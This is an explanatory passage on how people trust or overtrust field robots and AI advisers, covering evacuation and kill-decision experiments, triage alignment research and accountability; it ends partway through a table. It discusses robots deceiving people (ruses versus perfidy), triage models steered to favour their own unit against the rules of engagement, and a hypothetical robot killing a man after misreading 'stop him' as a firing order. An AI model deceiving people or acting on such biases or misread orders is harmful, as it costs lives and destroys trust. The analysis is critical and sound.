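People working beside a field agent have to decide whether to believe it, sometimes within a second. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their objectives when they are uncertain and vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour, such as firing because the screen reads "gun". A soldier can distrust a robot and still rely on it because she has no other information. Trustworthiness is how well the machine does a particular job under particular conditions.

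Calibrated trust is reliance that matches how reliable the machine is in the current situation. In the earlier base-rate example, the detector's flags were nearly always right at a position under assault but usually wrong on a street patrol. A team that relied on them equally in both places would be badly calibrated in at least one.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence, including one's own observations. It can make people act on a false alarm, or do nothing because no alarm sounded. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence for relying on it. When a robot labels a dark object in a corridor as a gun, either tendency can get someone killed.

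| | The object is a phone | The object is a gun |
|---|---|---|
| The team relies on the label too much | They shoot a harmless man | They react in time, and check less carefully next time |
| The team relies on the label too little | Nobody is hurt, and they learn to ignore the label | They stay in the open, and he may shoot one of them |
| The team's trust is calibrated | They take cover and challenge him, and he shows them the phone | They are behind cover if he raises it |

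To calibrate her trust in a machine, an officer needs to know how often she is right as well as how often the machine is. Suppose they give different answers to a yes-or-no question, their errors are unrelated, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. She should then follow whichever of them is right more often. If she is right 72% of the time and the machine 90%, the machine is right in 78% of their disagreements (0.28 × 0.9 = 0.252, against 0.72 × 0.1 = 0.072). If the machine is guessing, it is right in only 28% of them.

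### Following a robot that had just gone wrong

Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech tested whether people would follow a robot out of a building that seemed to be on fire. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, they recruited 42 volunteers, mostly students, without telling them the purpose of the study. A hidden researcher controlled a robot marked "Emergency Guide Robot", which led each volunteer to a conference room. For some, it first entered the wrong room and drove around in a circle twice. The team then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot was pointing them to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked exit they had come in through.

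*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) reports that all 26 participants in its main evacuation experiment followed the robot, although half had watched it lose its way minutes earlier. When the robot made obvious mistakes during the emergency itself, some other volunteers began to doubt it, but a few still followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture. Robinette told R&D World that only three of the 42 volunteers left through the marked exit.

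The volunteers in the main experiment were not obviously foolish to trust the robot, which had lit up, was pointing to an exit, and had made its earlier mistake on a less important job. But having just seen it fail hardly changed what they did, which surprised the researchers. In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people had stopped trusting a robot after it made mistakes. Asking soldiers in a classroom how far they would trust a robot may therefore reveal little about what they will do when an alarm is sounding.

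*Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023) describes a later experiment that also used a smoke alarm and a robot's offer to lead people to a distant, less familiar exit. About 95% of the 112 participants, who were tested alone or in groups, followed the robot's guidance. That figure does not by itself show over-reliance, because following a guide robot that works is sensible.

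### Random advice about whom to kill

Holbrook and colleagues measured how often people followed random advice from a robot. In each of 12 trials, a volunteer saw eight grey images for 0.65 seconds each, with a symbol on each showing whether the place contained enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the volunteer had to recall the symbol and rate her confidence. The robot agreed or disagreed with her at random. She then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded the volunteers that mistakes could kill children, and never told them which answers were right.

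| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 135, in a laboratory | 423, online |
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Decisions about firing reversed after it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final answers that were right after it disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

In the second experiment, people were right less than half the time after the robot disagreed with them, which is worse than guessing. Although the robots had introduced themselves as fallible, the volunteers in that experiment rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. Those who thought the robot more intelligent reversed their decisions more often. In both experiments, people were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, which suggests that they took the possible deaths seriously.

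Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task was nothing like real targeting, and they designed it to leave people unsure. Average confidence in the first answer was about 55 out of 100. Someone that unsure cannot easily recognise a useless robot, because she would also expect to disagree with an excellent robot half the time if she were guessing. The volunteers who stuck to their answers had been more confident from the start. The experiments therefore give the strongest evidence about people who can barely see the target themselves, which is also when a team is most likely to want a machine's opinion.

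### Experience with AI

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested whether people who know more about AI rely on it more sensibly. The study involved 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from an aircraft's shape whether it was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was correct or incorrect at random. The researchers also scored participants' knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it.

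People who scored lowest on AI background changed their answers after AI advice in about 20% of cases. The rate was 25% for people with middling scores and 16% for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. The result is suggestive, but some of the advice was correct, so changing an answer was not always a mistake. There were also few people at the top of the scale, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both questions testing knowledge of AI correctly.

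### Cadets

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Across all trials, including those in which the AI's advice was right, the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% and the civilians in 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, the chance of following it was about 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians, according to the study's statistical model.

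Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training may explain the gap, but they cannot show that it does. The cadets took the survey three years after the civilians, when AI was more familiar. They were also far better at identifying aircraft, getting 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the civilians, who were practically guessing. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores and background in AI, but it cannot account for every difference between cadets at an army academy and the general public.

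Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that aversion is much more common than automation bias. That figure is probably inflated. If 702 people each had five easy rounds, and four-ninths of those rounds included AI advice, there would be 1,560 trials with advice. The study analysed 1,592 for this group, so it appears to have included rounds in which the advice confirmed a person's correct first answer, and to have counted keeping that answer as rejecting the advice.

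*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) studied people who had spent longer with their adviser. For three months, 62 US military cadets worked in command exercises, 41 with a robot adviser and 21 with a human one. Each cadet then faced an imaginary choice between the lives of soldiers and civilians. The adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, in which 4 million civilians would die and all the soldiers would live. About half the cadets shifted towards that option, 20 of the 41 with a robot and 10 of the 21 with a human. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians instead, 28 of those 30 shifted again.

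The dilemma had no agreed answer, so the study tested influence more than over-reliance. Its most useful result is that robots changed the minds of as large a proportion of cadets as humans did, even though several cadets wrote that they did not trust a computer's morals. An army that surveyed its soldiers' trust in a robot could therefore badly underestimate how much the robot affects their decisions.

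### Two shootings and the value of a human check

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Breaking Defense reports that two of the war's 11 Patriot launches hit allied aircraft. Patriot's radar and computers detect and identify incoming objects and calculate where to intercept them. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that the manufacturer, Raytheon, describes the system as automated with a human override. Horowitz and Kahn describe a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid. They say the Army's habit of defaulting to automated settings made the failures worse.

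John Hawley is an Army psychologist with 35 years' experience with the Patriot missile system. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he wrote that an automated system in the hands of a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system", even if its manual describes how to override it.

The crew of the USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake. On 3 July 1988, during a fight with Iranian gunboats, the American cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The Navy's investigation found that the ship's Aegis combat system had recorded the aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code, while members of the crew reported a fighter descending towards them. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew rejected this. That slightly overstates what the system did, because its data were right but people still had to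 interpret them.

Arkin attributes the mistake partly to "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe. He argues that robots need not have this weakness. That may be true, but the language models that Li and colleagues tested also tended to ignore one side of contradictory reports.

Both weapons already had a human check. The Patriot crews' check added little because they mostly accepted what the machine displayed. On the Vincennes, the crew reached a bad conclusion despite having good data. If the person and the machine choose between the same two answers and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, human overrides improve the results only when more than half of them are right.

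For weapons, one of the two mistakes is usually worse than the other, so it makes sense to require both the person and the machine to accept a shot. This rule might have saved the airliner if the software could have treated a climbing aircraft with a civilian code as a reason to hold fire. It would not have saved the Tornado, because the firing crew and the machine agreed. The crew needed separate information, such as a flight plan or a call to another unit, and permission to wait for it.

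Even operators who have time to check may not do so. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) describes a radiotherapy machine, the Therac-25, that often halted with unexplained error messages. Operators had to press P to continue, and did so dozens of times a day or more. When a real malfunction occurred, they pressed P again, and in one case an operator unknowingly gave a patient several overdoses. The team could likewise come to authorise the corridor robot to fire without checking if they press the switch at every prompt in every exercise.

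### Names, voices and attachment

Julie Carpenter, then a researcher at the University of Washington, interviewed 23 US military bomb-disposal personnel about their robots. They called the robots tools, but many also gave them names, and some described feeling angry or sad when an explosion destroyed one. They said these feelings did not affect their decisions. That may be true, but the interviews could not test it, and Tossell and colleagues' study of cadets shows that people's accounts of their trust can match their behaviour poorly. If such feelings do affect decisions, an operator might hesitate to send a robot he likes towards a bomb and put himself at risk instead.

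Giving a robot a name and a voice has practical benefits. A name lets a leader address one robot among several, and a voice lets her get information from it while watching her surroundings. People may also maintain a machine better if they like it. A personality is harder to justify, because it can increase trust without making the machine more reliable.

In Holbrook and colleagues' second experiment, people reversed their answers 65.1% of the time when a plain robot disagreed through a text box, 67.9% when a talking humanoid disagreed, and 68.9% when a talking machine without a human shape disagreed. The talking robots reacted to each choice in conversational language, which seems to have mattered more than a face. In the first experiment, whether the humanoid was in the room or on a screen made no difference.

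Three or four extra reversals per 100 disagreements could lead to deaths across an army. But the plain robot still changed people's minds in about two-thirds of cases, so removing the personality would not solve most of the problem. A field agent should probably have a short name and a clear, neutral voice, and should not act hurt, pleased or confident.

### What designers can do

Telling people how reliable a machine is can help those who know how to use that information. In the aircraft task, the advice came either from a source that had "undergone extensive testing and training" or from one that was still being tested. The West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for the well-tested source (8.5% against 4.6%), while comparable civilians barely distinguished between the two (11.7% against 11.4%). A field agent could be more specific, with a label such as "gun: about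 half of these are wrong in a building like this".

Gagan Bansal and colleagues reported in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was right. People who saw explanations were no more accurate than people who saw only the AI's confidence. A fluent explanation can make a wrong label seem well reasoned. Kahn and colleagues cite research that explanations can increase misplaced trust when they are too simple or very demanding, especially among people who know little about AI. The methods that work best make people engage critically with the output and verify it. A close-up of the object in the man's hand would therefore be better than a sentence explaining why the software labelled it a gun, since the leader can judge the picture herself.

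Admitting error also does less to prevent overreliance than it might seem. Holbrook and colleagues' robots said at the start that they could be wrong, but people still deferred to them. In an earlier experiment described in the same paper, people found a robot that reacted to its mistake with humanlike emotion more trustworthy than a neutral robot that had made no mistake. An apology can therefore increase trust when trust should fall. A useful admission changes what the team does next, for example "I mislabelled a torch on the last floor, so check my gun labels in this light."

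Another approach is to make people commit to a judgement before they see the machine's. This is not enough by itself, because volunteers in Holbrook and colleagues' experiments did so and still reversed most of their answers when the robot disagreed. It may still help, since the experiments had no comparison group that saw the robot's answer first. Holbrook and colleagues cite a study of meal planning in which interventions that forced people to think analytically reduced over-reliance on an AI. They suggest requiring a period of deliberation before the advice appears, or showing it only on request. Both suit a commander planning a strike better than an officer facing a man 12 metres away. In the corridor, team members could at most be asked to call out what they see before the robot announces its label.

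Some evidence supports including deliberate failures in training. In a 2008 laboratory study by Elin Bahner and colleagues, people who had experienced an automated aid's failures in training checked its advice more thoroughly than people who had only heard that it could fail. A review quoted by Kahn and colleagues found more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. People get little practice at catching a machine's mistakes when it rarely makes them. But the evacuation study suggests that seeing one failure on an unrelated task helps little.

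Trainers must also avoid teaching people to ignore the machine. If a robot is wrong in half of all exercises but only one in 50 real cases, its team will reject good warnings. Trainers should instead use exercises to teach the conditions in which it fails, such as dim light or a phone held at arm's length. Management also affects how much people rely on a machine. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis, and concludes that organisations can use the same technology differently depending on their training, doctrine and procedures. It adds that accidents remain possible even where efforts to limit automation bias succeed.

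### People outside the team

A bystander, or an enemy trying to surrender, has had no training with the robot and has to work out within seconds what its goal is and what will make it shoot. Research on robot movement by Anca Dragan and colleagues (2013) distinguishes predictable motion from legible motion. Predictable motion is what someone expects if they already know the robot's goal, and this is what the robot's team needs. Legible motion lets someone who doesn't know the goal infer it quickly, which is what the bystander or surrendering enemy needs.

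Some designs make it impossible for people to tell what an armed robot is about to do. If the camera and the gun share a mount, the robot cannot look at a person without aiming at him, and he may reasonably run. A separate camera would let the robot watch him with its weapon lowered. The loudspeaker should give one short instruction at a time, in the languages people in the area speak, and lights or gestures should repeat it for anyone who cannot hear. Designers should test the design and its signals on frightened people who don't know the robot, because the engineers already know how to interpret it.

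People outside the team can also trust a robot too much. The volunteers in the evacuation study were effectively bystanders, and nearly all of them went where the robot pointed. A resident of the building being searched would probably do the same, so the robot should not direct anyone to an exit the team has not checked.

Arkin and colleagues treat deception as the counterpart of trust. They use interdependence theory, a psychological account of how people's choices affect one another's outcomes, to model when a robot should trust or deceive a human, and they acknowledge that this ability raises ethical problems. The law of armed conflict permits ruses such as camouflage, decoys and false information. It forbids perfidy, which includes killing or capturing an enemy by leading him to believe that the law protects him and then betraying that belief. A military robot may therefore make noise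 on one staircase while the soldiers use another, but it may not display a red cross to get close enough to shoot, or fire on people after promising them safety if they come out.

Police robots need at least as strict a rule about promises of safety. A suspect who thinks a robot's promise may be false has less reason to put down his gun, and one well-publicised false promise could make many later suspects harder to arrest. A field agent should also never deceive its own team, even to stop them making a mistake, because they would then have to doubt its warnings.

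### Whether to believe the label

In the corridor, the leader should take cover when the robot labels the man a threat, but the label is a poor reason to shoot. She can move behind a wall without deciding whether the label is right, because doing so does little harm if the man is holding a phone. She should trust her own view over the label if she has seen the object clearly, and the label should not make her feel surer of what she saw. The man also has to decide what to believe. The robot should tell him to stop and keep his hands still, and it should keep its weapon pointed away from him while the team covers him from behind the wall. If it promises him safety for complying, the team has to keep that promise.

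## Rescue, bomb disposal and battlefield triage

Most field agents carry no weapon, but their actions can still kill people. A rescue robot that turns left in a collapsed building may reach one trapped person and leave another waiting. It can dislodge a slab above a survivor, or advise a survivor over its loudspeaker to stay put when they should crawl out. If it stops searching too early, misses a faint voice and reports the room empty, the rescuers will probably dig somewhere else.

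Suppose robots look into 100 gaps in the rubble, and three of the gaps hold someone alive. The robots detect 80% of living people and never raise a false alarm, so on average they find 2.4 people and miss 0.6. Only about one in 160 of the gaps they report as empty has anyone in it, which is a good reason to search elsewhere first but not to bring in excavators. The robots should therefore report "no sign of life detected" instead of "clear", and mention anything that might have masked a voice, such as machinery running nearby. Mine-clearing machines raise the same problem over a longer period, because a machine that destroys 99% of 200 mines leaves two in ground that farmers will later walk on.

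### Whom to help first

Triage means sorting casualties into an order of treatment when there is not enough help for everyone at once. Medics often use four groups: immediate (needs treatment now to survive), delayed (can wait), minimal (has minor injuries) and expectant (will probably die even if treated). Any such sorting depends on a rule about who should have priority, and three rules are common.

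- **Worst injured first** favours whoever is in most danger, even if treatment is unlikely to save them.
- **Most lives saved** favours the order with the highest expected number of survivors.
- **Own side first** favours the rescuer's comrades.

The ICRC explains that under the law of armed conflict, only medical reasons can justify treating one wounded person before another, so a force may not put its own wounded first because of their nationality. An injury does not have to be severe for a person to count as wounded, according to Gillard (2026) in the Chatham House paper *Addressing the crisis of medical care in armed conflict*. But the person must refrain from hostile acts, so anyone who keeps shooting while injured is not legally one of the wounded. Under the customary rules in The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Wounded and sick persons*, each side must also search for, collect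 and evacuate the wounded whenever circumstances permit, without non-medical distinctions. The law therefore applies to the route a search robot takes as well as to what it does when it arrives.

The other two rules both rest on medical reasons, and the law does not clearly choose between them. Nor does war give doctors a looser standard. According to the World Medical Association's *WMA Regulations in Times of Armed Conflict and Other Situations of Violence* (2012), medical ethics is identical in war and in peace. (In 2023 the World Medical Association revised the text and reclassified it as a statement.)

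### One robot, two casualties

Suppose a robot can reach two casualties but can treat only one at a time. The man has a 0.9 chance of surviving if treated first and 0.5 if treated second. The woman, who is more seriously injured, has a 0.4 chance if treated first and 0.1 if treated second. The last two rows of the table assume that their survival outcomes are independent.

| | Man first | Woman first |
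|---|---|---|
| His chance of survival | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Her chance of survival | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Expected survivors | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Chance that at least one survives | 91% | 70% |
| Chance that both survive | 9% | 20% |

To save the most lives, the robot should treat the man first, because waiting lowers his probability of survival by 0.4 and the woman's by only 0.3. His better odds don't matter by themselves. If he could wait without getting worse, the robot should treat her first.

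A rule of treating the worst injured first sends it to the woman. On average, this loses one more life in every ten such pairs than treating the man first. It is still a reasonable choice because it leaves both people with a fair chance, whereas treating the man first comes close to abandoning her.

If the robot follows the rule of helping its own side first, its choice depends on the uniforms. When the man is a comrade and the woman an enemy, this rule happens to produce the same choice as saving the most lives, so an inspector who looked only at that choice would see nothing wrong. The inspector could test the robot by swapping the uniforms and keeping the injuries the same. A lawful robot would still help the two people in the same order.

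Small errors can also change the result. If the man's chance when treated second is really 0.6, the two orders tie, and at 0.7 treating the woman first is better, with 1.1 expected survivors instead of 1.0. A robot is unlikely to know such a number to within 0.1. If it considers 0.3 and 0.7 equally likely, the average is still 0.5, so it should still start with the man if it has to choose at once. A quick measurement that showed which value was right would raise the expected number of survivors from 1.0 to 1.05, so it is worth making only if the delay reduces expected survivors by less than 0.05.

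A robot that picks the woman may estimate that the man can wait, or it may put extra weight on saving whoever is worse injured. With the chances in the table, her survival would have to count for at least a third more than his. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) separates probability estimates from weights in hospital triage. It asks a model for the probability that a patient needs emergency care, and in a separate query for a decision. It also repeats the decision query with seven stated ratios for how bad a missed emergency is compared with an unnecessary referral. The distinction matters for repairs because a wrong probability calls for better sensors or training, while a wrong weight calls for different instructions.

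### Profiling experts who disagree

In the Moment is a DARPA programme for decisions on which trusted experts disagree. DARPA (2022) planned a first phase on triage in small units and a second on mass casualties. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* reports that the second phase began in April 2025, but that it extends the work to cybersecurity. *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) quotes the programme's stated aim of developing algorithms that can take over "human-off-the-loop decision-making responsibilities" in areas such as combat triage.

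Researchers in the programme describe each expert by a few attributes. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, use four:

- how far she favours patients who are not to blame for what happened (merit)
- how far she favours her own unit (affiliation)
- how far she protects herself when treating people in danger (personal safety)
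- whether she looks for more casualties or stays with the ones she has.

Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, explain how one team builds a profile. A medic takes psychological tests and then answers a series of hard cases, which the team calls probes. In one, she sees two casualties and picks one of five courses of action. The team turns her answers into a probability distribution, because someone who usually maximises the number of survivors won't do so every time. It then compares her distribution, P, with the AI's, Q, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

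JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P ÷ M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q ÷ M), where M = (P + Q) ÷ 2

The result is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. If the medic chooses the option that saves the most lives in 80% of cases and the AI does so in 50%, the result is about 0.07.

A medic and an AI can match on such a score and still disagree often. If each chooses the option that saves the most lives in half the cases, but in opposite halves, their distributions are identical even though they disagree in every case. The profiles are also based on few answers. Cohn and colleagues estimated that they needed 30 to 50 probes per person for each scenario, but used about 12 per attribute in one study and six in the next.

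### Setting a model to a profile

Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) published the programme's first triage dataset, with 62 written scenarios, in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*. Of these scenarios, 21 test utilitarianism (saving the most people), 12 moral desert, 12 continuing care for current patients, 8 risk aversion, 6 fairness and 3 sticking to protocol. Each scenario's writer labelled its answers as high or low on the attribute it tested, and at least one other researcher reviewed the labels.

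The team steered a model toward an attribute setting by describing it in the prompt. They then took five answers under the target setting and five under its opposite, and counted the second five as negative votes. The scores below combine accuracy at the high and low settings, so a model has to follow both to do well.

| Model | No setting | Setting in the prompt | Prompt and voting |
|---|---|---|---|
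| Falcon 7B | 41.3 | 42.1 | 42.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 42.1 | 63.0 | 81.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 45.9 | 56.8 | 73.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 43.8 | 74.7 | 84.3 |

Three of the four models became much easier to steer. But "accuracy" means choosing the answer whose label fits the setting, so a model set to low fairness scores a point for choosing an unfair answer. The table does not measure how many patients would live. The models are also small and date from 2023.

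In *Large Language Model Regression for Fine-grained and Aligned Decision-Making in Medical Triage*, Adams, Veenhuis and colleagues (2025) have the model rate each option from 0 to 100 on the attribute, guided by a few solved examples. Simple arithmetic, rather than the model, then picks the option closest to the target. This raised the average alignment score by 31% over a model with no target. It also leaves a record of the ratings and the target that an investigator can check. McVay and colleagues report that aligned systems outperformed unaligned ones on all four attributes in their study, and that the advantage held across different language models, including DeepSeek.

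### Would medics hand over the decision?

The programme's main test is whether triage professionals would delegate to the aligned algorithm. They see decisions made by that algorithm, an unaligned one and a human, without knowing which is which, and say whom they would delegate to. The programme's manager, Matt Turek, described this plan in I-Connect007's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts*.

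In an early trial by Cohn and colleagues with 32 medics, doctors, nurses and paramedics, closer alignment did not reliably predict trust. After the team redesigned the scenarios, closer alignment predicted trust and delegation for one attribute, saving the most lives, but not for the other, patients' later quality of life. Effects for both attributes appeared when the team rescored the same data by a new method. A result found this way needs to be confirmed in a new trial, because researchers who try several scoring methods are more likely to find one that works by chance.

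McVay and colleagues report that 64 military medical staff, mostly combat medics, chose an aligned system over an unaligned one in 85% of decisions. They had to choose one of the two, so the figure doesn't mean that they would delegate 85% of their triage decisions to it. Alignment and trust ratings were weakly correlated, at about 0.22, which corresponds to about 5% of the variation in trust.

Smith and colleagues tested 263 civilians with no medical training. When the AI made the same choice as the participant, the odds of a higher trust rating rose by 87%. Participants had little basis for judging whether either choice was medically sound, so they probably trusted the AI more because it agreed with them. Explanations helped most when the AI agreed with the participant.

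Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes a goal of raising the share of decisions that people delegate from 60% to 85%. Measuring success by delegation is a problem because people also defer to robots that give random advice, as the missile experiments found. *Human-Aligned AI Must Counter Overtrust* (2025) argues that an aligned system will often need to estimate how much people overtrust it and push back. On that view, a good triage system would sometimes discourage people from delegating to it, even though this would lower its delegation score.

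### Matching an expert and being right

Matching a robot's values to a medic's is useful in triage, where someone has to choose between treating the worst injured first and saving the most lives. A medic who leaves a robot with two casualties while she runs to a third may want it to carry on as she would. If her values are lawful and her medical judgement is sound, a robot that follows them gives those two casualties the care she would have given.

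But some of the attributes describe preferences that nobody is allowed to act on. In an example from Adams and colleagues, the rules of engagement require medics to treat American and other casualties neutrally. One patient is a soldier from the medic's unit with substantial internal injuries, and the other is an enemy with a severe thigh wound. The unaligned model treats the enemy first and cites the rules. The model aligned to a target of 90 for "ingroup bias" matches its target but breaks the rules, treating the soldier first because he has "closer group affiliation". Treating him first might be right on medical grounds, since internal injuries can kill quickly, but that was not the model's reason.

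The demonstration in *ALIGN* (2025), a related system, has the same flaw. A thief is more seriously injured than the person who tried to stop him. The unaligned model treats the thief first, while the model set to high moral desert first treats the person who tried to stop him, because that person has more "moral merit". Blame is not a medical reason to delay someone's treatment, although many people would sympathise with the choice.

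Measuring these biases is useful because medics do have them and an army should want to know, but building them into a robot is much harder to justify. It also makes little sense for a robot to copy medics' concern for their own safety. A medic may reasonably hang back from a casualty under fire, but a robot set to match her would delay treatment to protect only itself.

A robot that reproduces an expert's choices can also reproduce her factual mistakes, such as underestimating internal bleeding. But a robot can be worth using even if it doesn't share her values exactly. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* shows that delegating a particular kind of problem can be rational despite significant misalignment, if the agent is more accurate or opens up better options. A medic who prefers to treat the worst injured first might sensibly rely on a robot that prioritizes saving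 the most lives if it can measure blood pressure in a tunnel she can't enter. Delegating every kind of problem to it would require near-perfect alignment.

The choice of profile also affects the casualties. A patient's chances already depend a little on which human medic arrives, and nobody can prevent that, but with software somebody chooses how patients' treatment will vary. A medical service should therefore give no weight to merit or affiliation, settle the lawful trade-offs in public, and leave individual profiles for the remaining decisions, such as when to stop treating one patient and look for others.

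### Who goes in first

Robin Murphy, a roboticist at Texas A&M University, had worked at 30 disasters by the time of the Surfside apartment collapse in Florida, according to Texas A&M (2021). Murphy (2010) distinguishes bomb-disposal robots, which mostly duplicate what technicians already do, from rescue robots, which do things people have not done before. This difference affects whether a person or a robot should go first. Once police have cleared the street around a bomb, an extra half hour does little harm, so the robot should nearly always go first unless somebody is trapped beside the device. Technicians who have grown fond of a robot may need reminding of this. At a nuclear accident, people's radiation dose rises with every minute inside, which is another reason to send a robot. Ground robots went into the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and Murphy was part of a team that used drones to measure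 radiation there, according to NSF's *Robots to the rescue*.

In a collapsed building, sending the robot first may use up time that a trapped person needs. Murphy puts the survival window at about 48 hours. About a fifth of survivors are deeply trapped. Finding each of them takes 12 to 18 hours, and a team of ten then needs another 4 to 10 hours to dig them out. Medical help often comes only in the last 20 minutes or so. A robot that gets through a narrow gap early could bring a survivor water and talk to them hours before anyone else arrives, but it should not promise a rescue time that no rescuer has given.

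Suppose four rescuers trying to reach a trapped woman each run a 2% risk of death if they go straight in. A robot could scout the route first and cut this risk to 0.5%, but the 20-minute delay would lower her chance of survival by 5 percentage points. Scouting would save an expected 0.06 lives among the rescuers (4 × 0.015) and lose an expected 0.05 through the delay, so it is barely worthwhile. With two rescuers, it would save only 0.03, so they should go straight in. The case for scouting is stronger when rescuers are unsure whether anyone is alive inside. If the chance is only 30%, the expected loss from the delay falls to 0.015, and the robot should go first whether there are two rescuers or four.

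These numbers also apply only if the robot is already on site. In Robohub's *An expert on search and rescue robots explains the technologies*, an interview after the Surfside collapse, Murphy said a ground robot costs $50,000 to $150,000, while a drone can cost as little as $1,000. Few fire departments could afford a ground robot, and she thought the field was at about the same level as 20 years earlier. A rule that a robot must always go first could leave rescuers waiting for one from another city.

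Responders have used robots in many disasters, with limited results. CRASAR's *The Legacy of 9/11 for Disaster Robotics* gives Murphy's count of 49 disasters in 17 countries where responders had used robots since the World Trade Center attack, including 24 with ground robots. Murphy's *Trial by Fire* (2004) reports that the robots at the World Trade Center, all driven by remote control, found many sets of remains but no survivors. In fires, the clearest benefit is that commanders can withdraw people and keep fighting the fire. During the Notre-Dame fire in 2019, commanders pulled firefighters out of the nave and sent in a remote-controlled robot with a water cannon.

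If robots make operations safer, commanders may also be tempted to accept more dangerous ones. Economists call this risk compensation, and have long debated how much it affects drivers with safer cars. If a robot cuts the risk per mission to a quarter and a commander sends out four times as many missions, her team is no safer. The extra missions can still be justified if they save people, but not if they recover property, and in war people on the other side bear some of the added risk without having any say. It is an open question whether robots have this effect on rescue or bomb-disposal teams. A service could find out by recording the missions it accepts and declines as well as its injuries, since injuries per mission would fall even if total injuries did not.

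### When stopping costs a life

Freezing usually spares a life when the robot is armed, but in a rescue it may let someone die. In the triage example, a robot that stalls for as long as one treatment takes leaves the man with at most a 0.5 chance of survival and the woman with at most 0.1. The expected number of survivors falls from 1.0 to 0.6 or less, whereas choosing the worse order would have lowered it by only 0.1. A robot that cannot decide between two defensible orders should therefore pick one at random and stick to it, like the robot in Asimov's novel.

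If an armed robot asks a person for help with a decision and gets no reply, it should treat that as a refusal, whereas a rescue robot should wait for a set time and then follow a plan that people approved beforehand. The right plan for a lost link depends on what the robot is doing when contact fails and whether anyone's condition is worsening.

| What the robot is doing | Sensible default |
|---|---|
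| Carrying a casualty out by a known route | Keep going |
| Pressing on a wound | Stay and keep pressing |
| Lifting or cutting debris near someone | Stop, and keep holding any load |
| Blocking the only way in | Back out |
| Handling a bomb in an empty street | Stop |

In all these cases, the robot continues help it has already started and does not start anything it cannot undo. This is sometimes the wrong choice, for instance if the known route has caught fire, so the robot still has to watch for changes.

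The robot in the corridor needs both kinds of default. If it is unsure about the man, it should keep its weapon locked but not block the team, because people wounded in the earlier shooting may be bleeding upstairs. If the man and an officer are both shot and the robot carries the only tourniquet, then once the man is no longer a threat, it should take the tourniquet to whoever would be harmed more by waiting. Neither the officer's uniform nor anything the man may have done should affect that choice.

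## Who is accountable when the agent causes harm

Suppose the robot in the corridor shot the man dead, and the dark object turned out to be a phone. Nobody pressed a switch to fire, because this police force had bought a robot that accepts a leader's spoken order as permission, and the robot's language model classified "stop him" as such an order. The man's family would want to know who was accountable, and "accountable" could mean four different things.

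- **Moral blame** is deserved criticism for acting badly. It depends on what a person knew, what she intended and what else she could have done.
- **Criminal guilt** is liability to punishment for an offence. A court needs proof of a particular act and usually of a particular state of mind.
- **A duty to compensate** is an obligation to pay for harm or repair it. People can owe compensation without having done anything wrong.
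- **A duty to explain** is an obligation to give a truthful account of what happened to those entitled to one.

Punishment, the duty to compensate and the duty to explain what happened can fall on different people or organisations even when no machine is involved. In July 2005, London police officers shot dead Jean Charles de Menezes, an electrician they had mistaken for a suicide bomber. Prosecutors charged none of the officers. A jury convicted the police force itself of a health and safety offence, the judge fined it £175,000, and the force later paid the family compensation. The officers gave their accounts at an inquest, where the jury declined to find that the killing was lawful.

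### Who bears what in the corridor

| | Moral blame | Criminal guilt | Duty to compensate | Duty to explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team leader | Little, unless her training covered this | Very unlikely | Usually falls on her employer | What she saw and what she meant |
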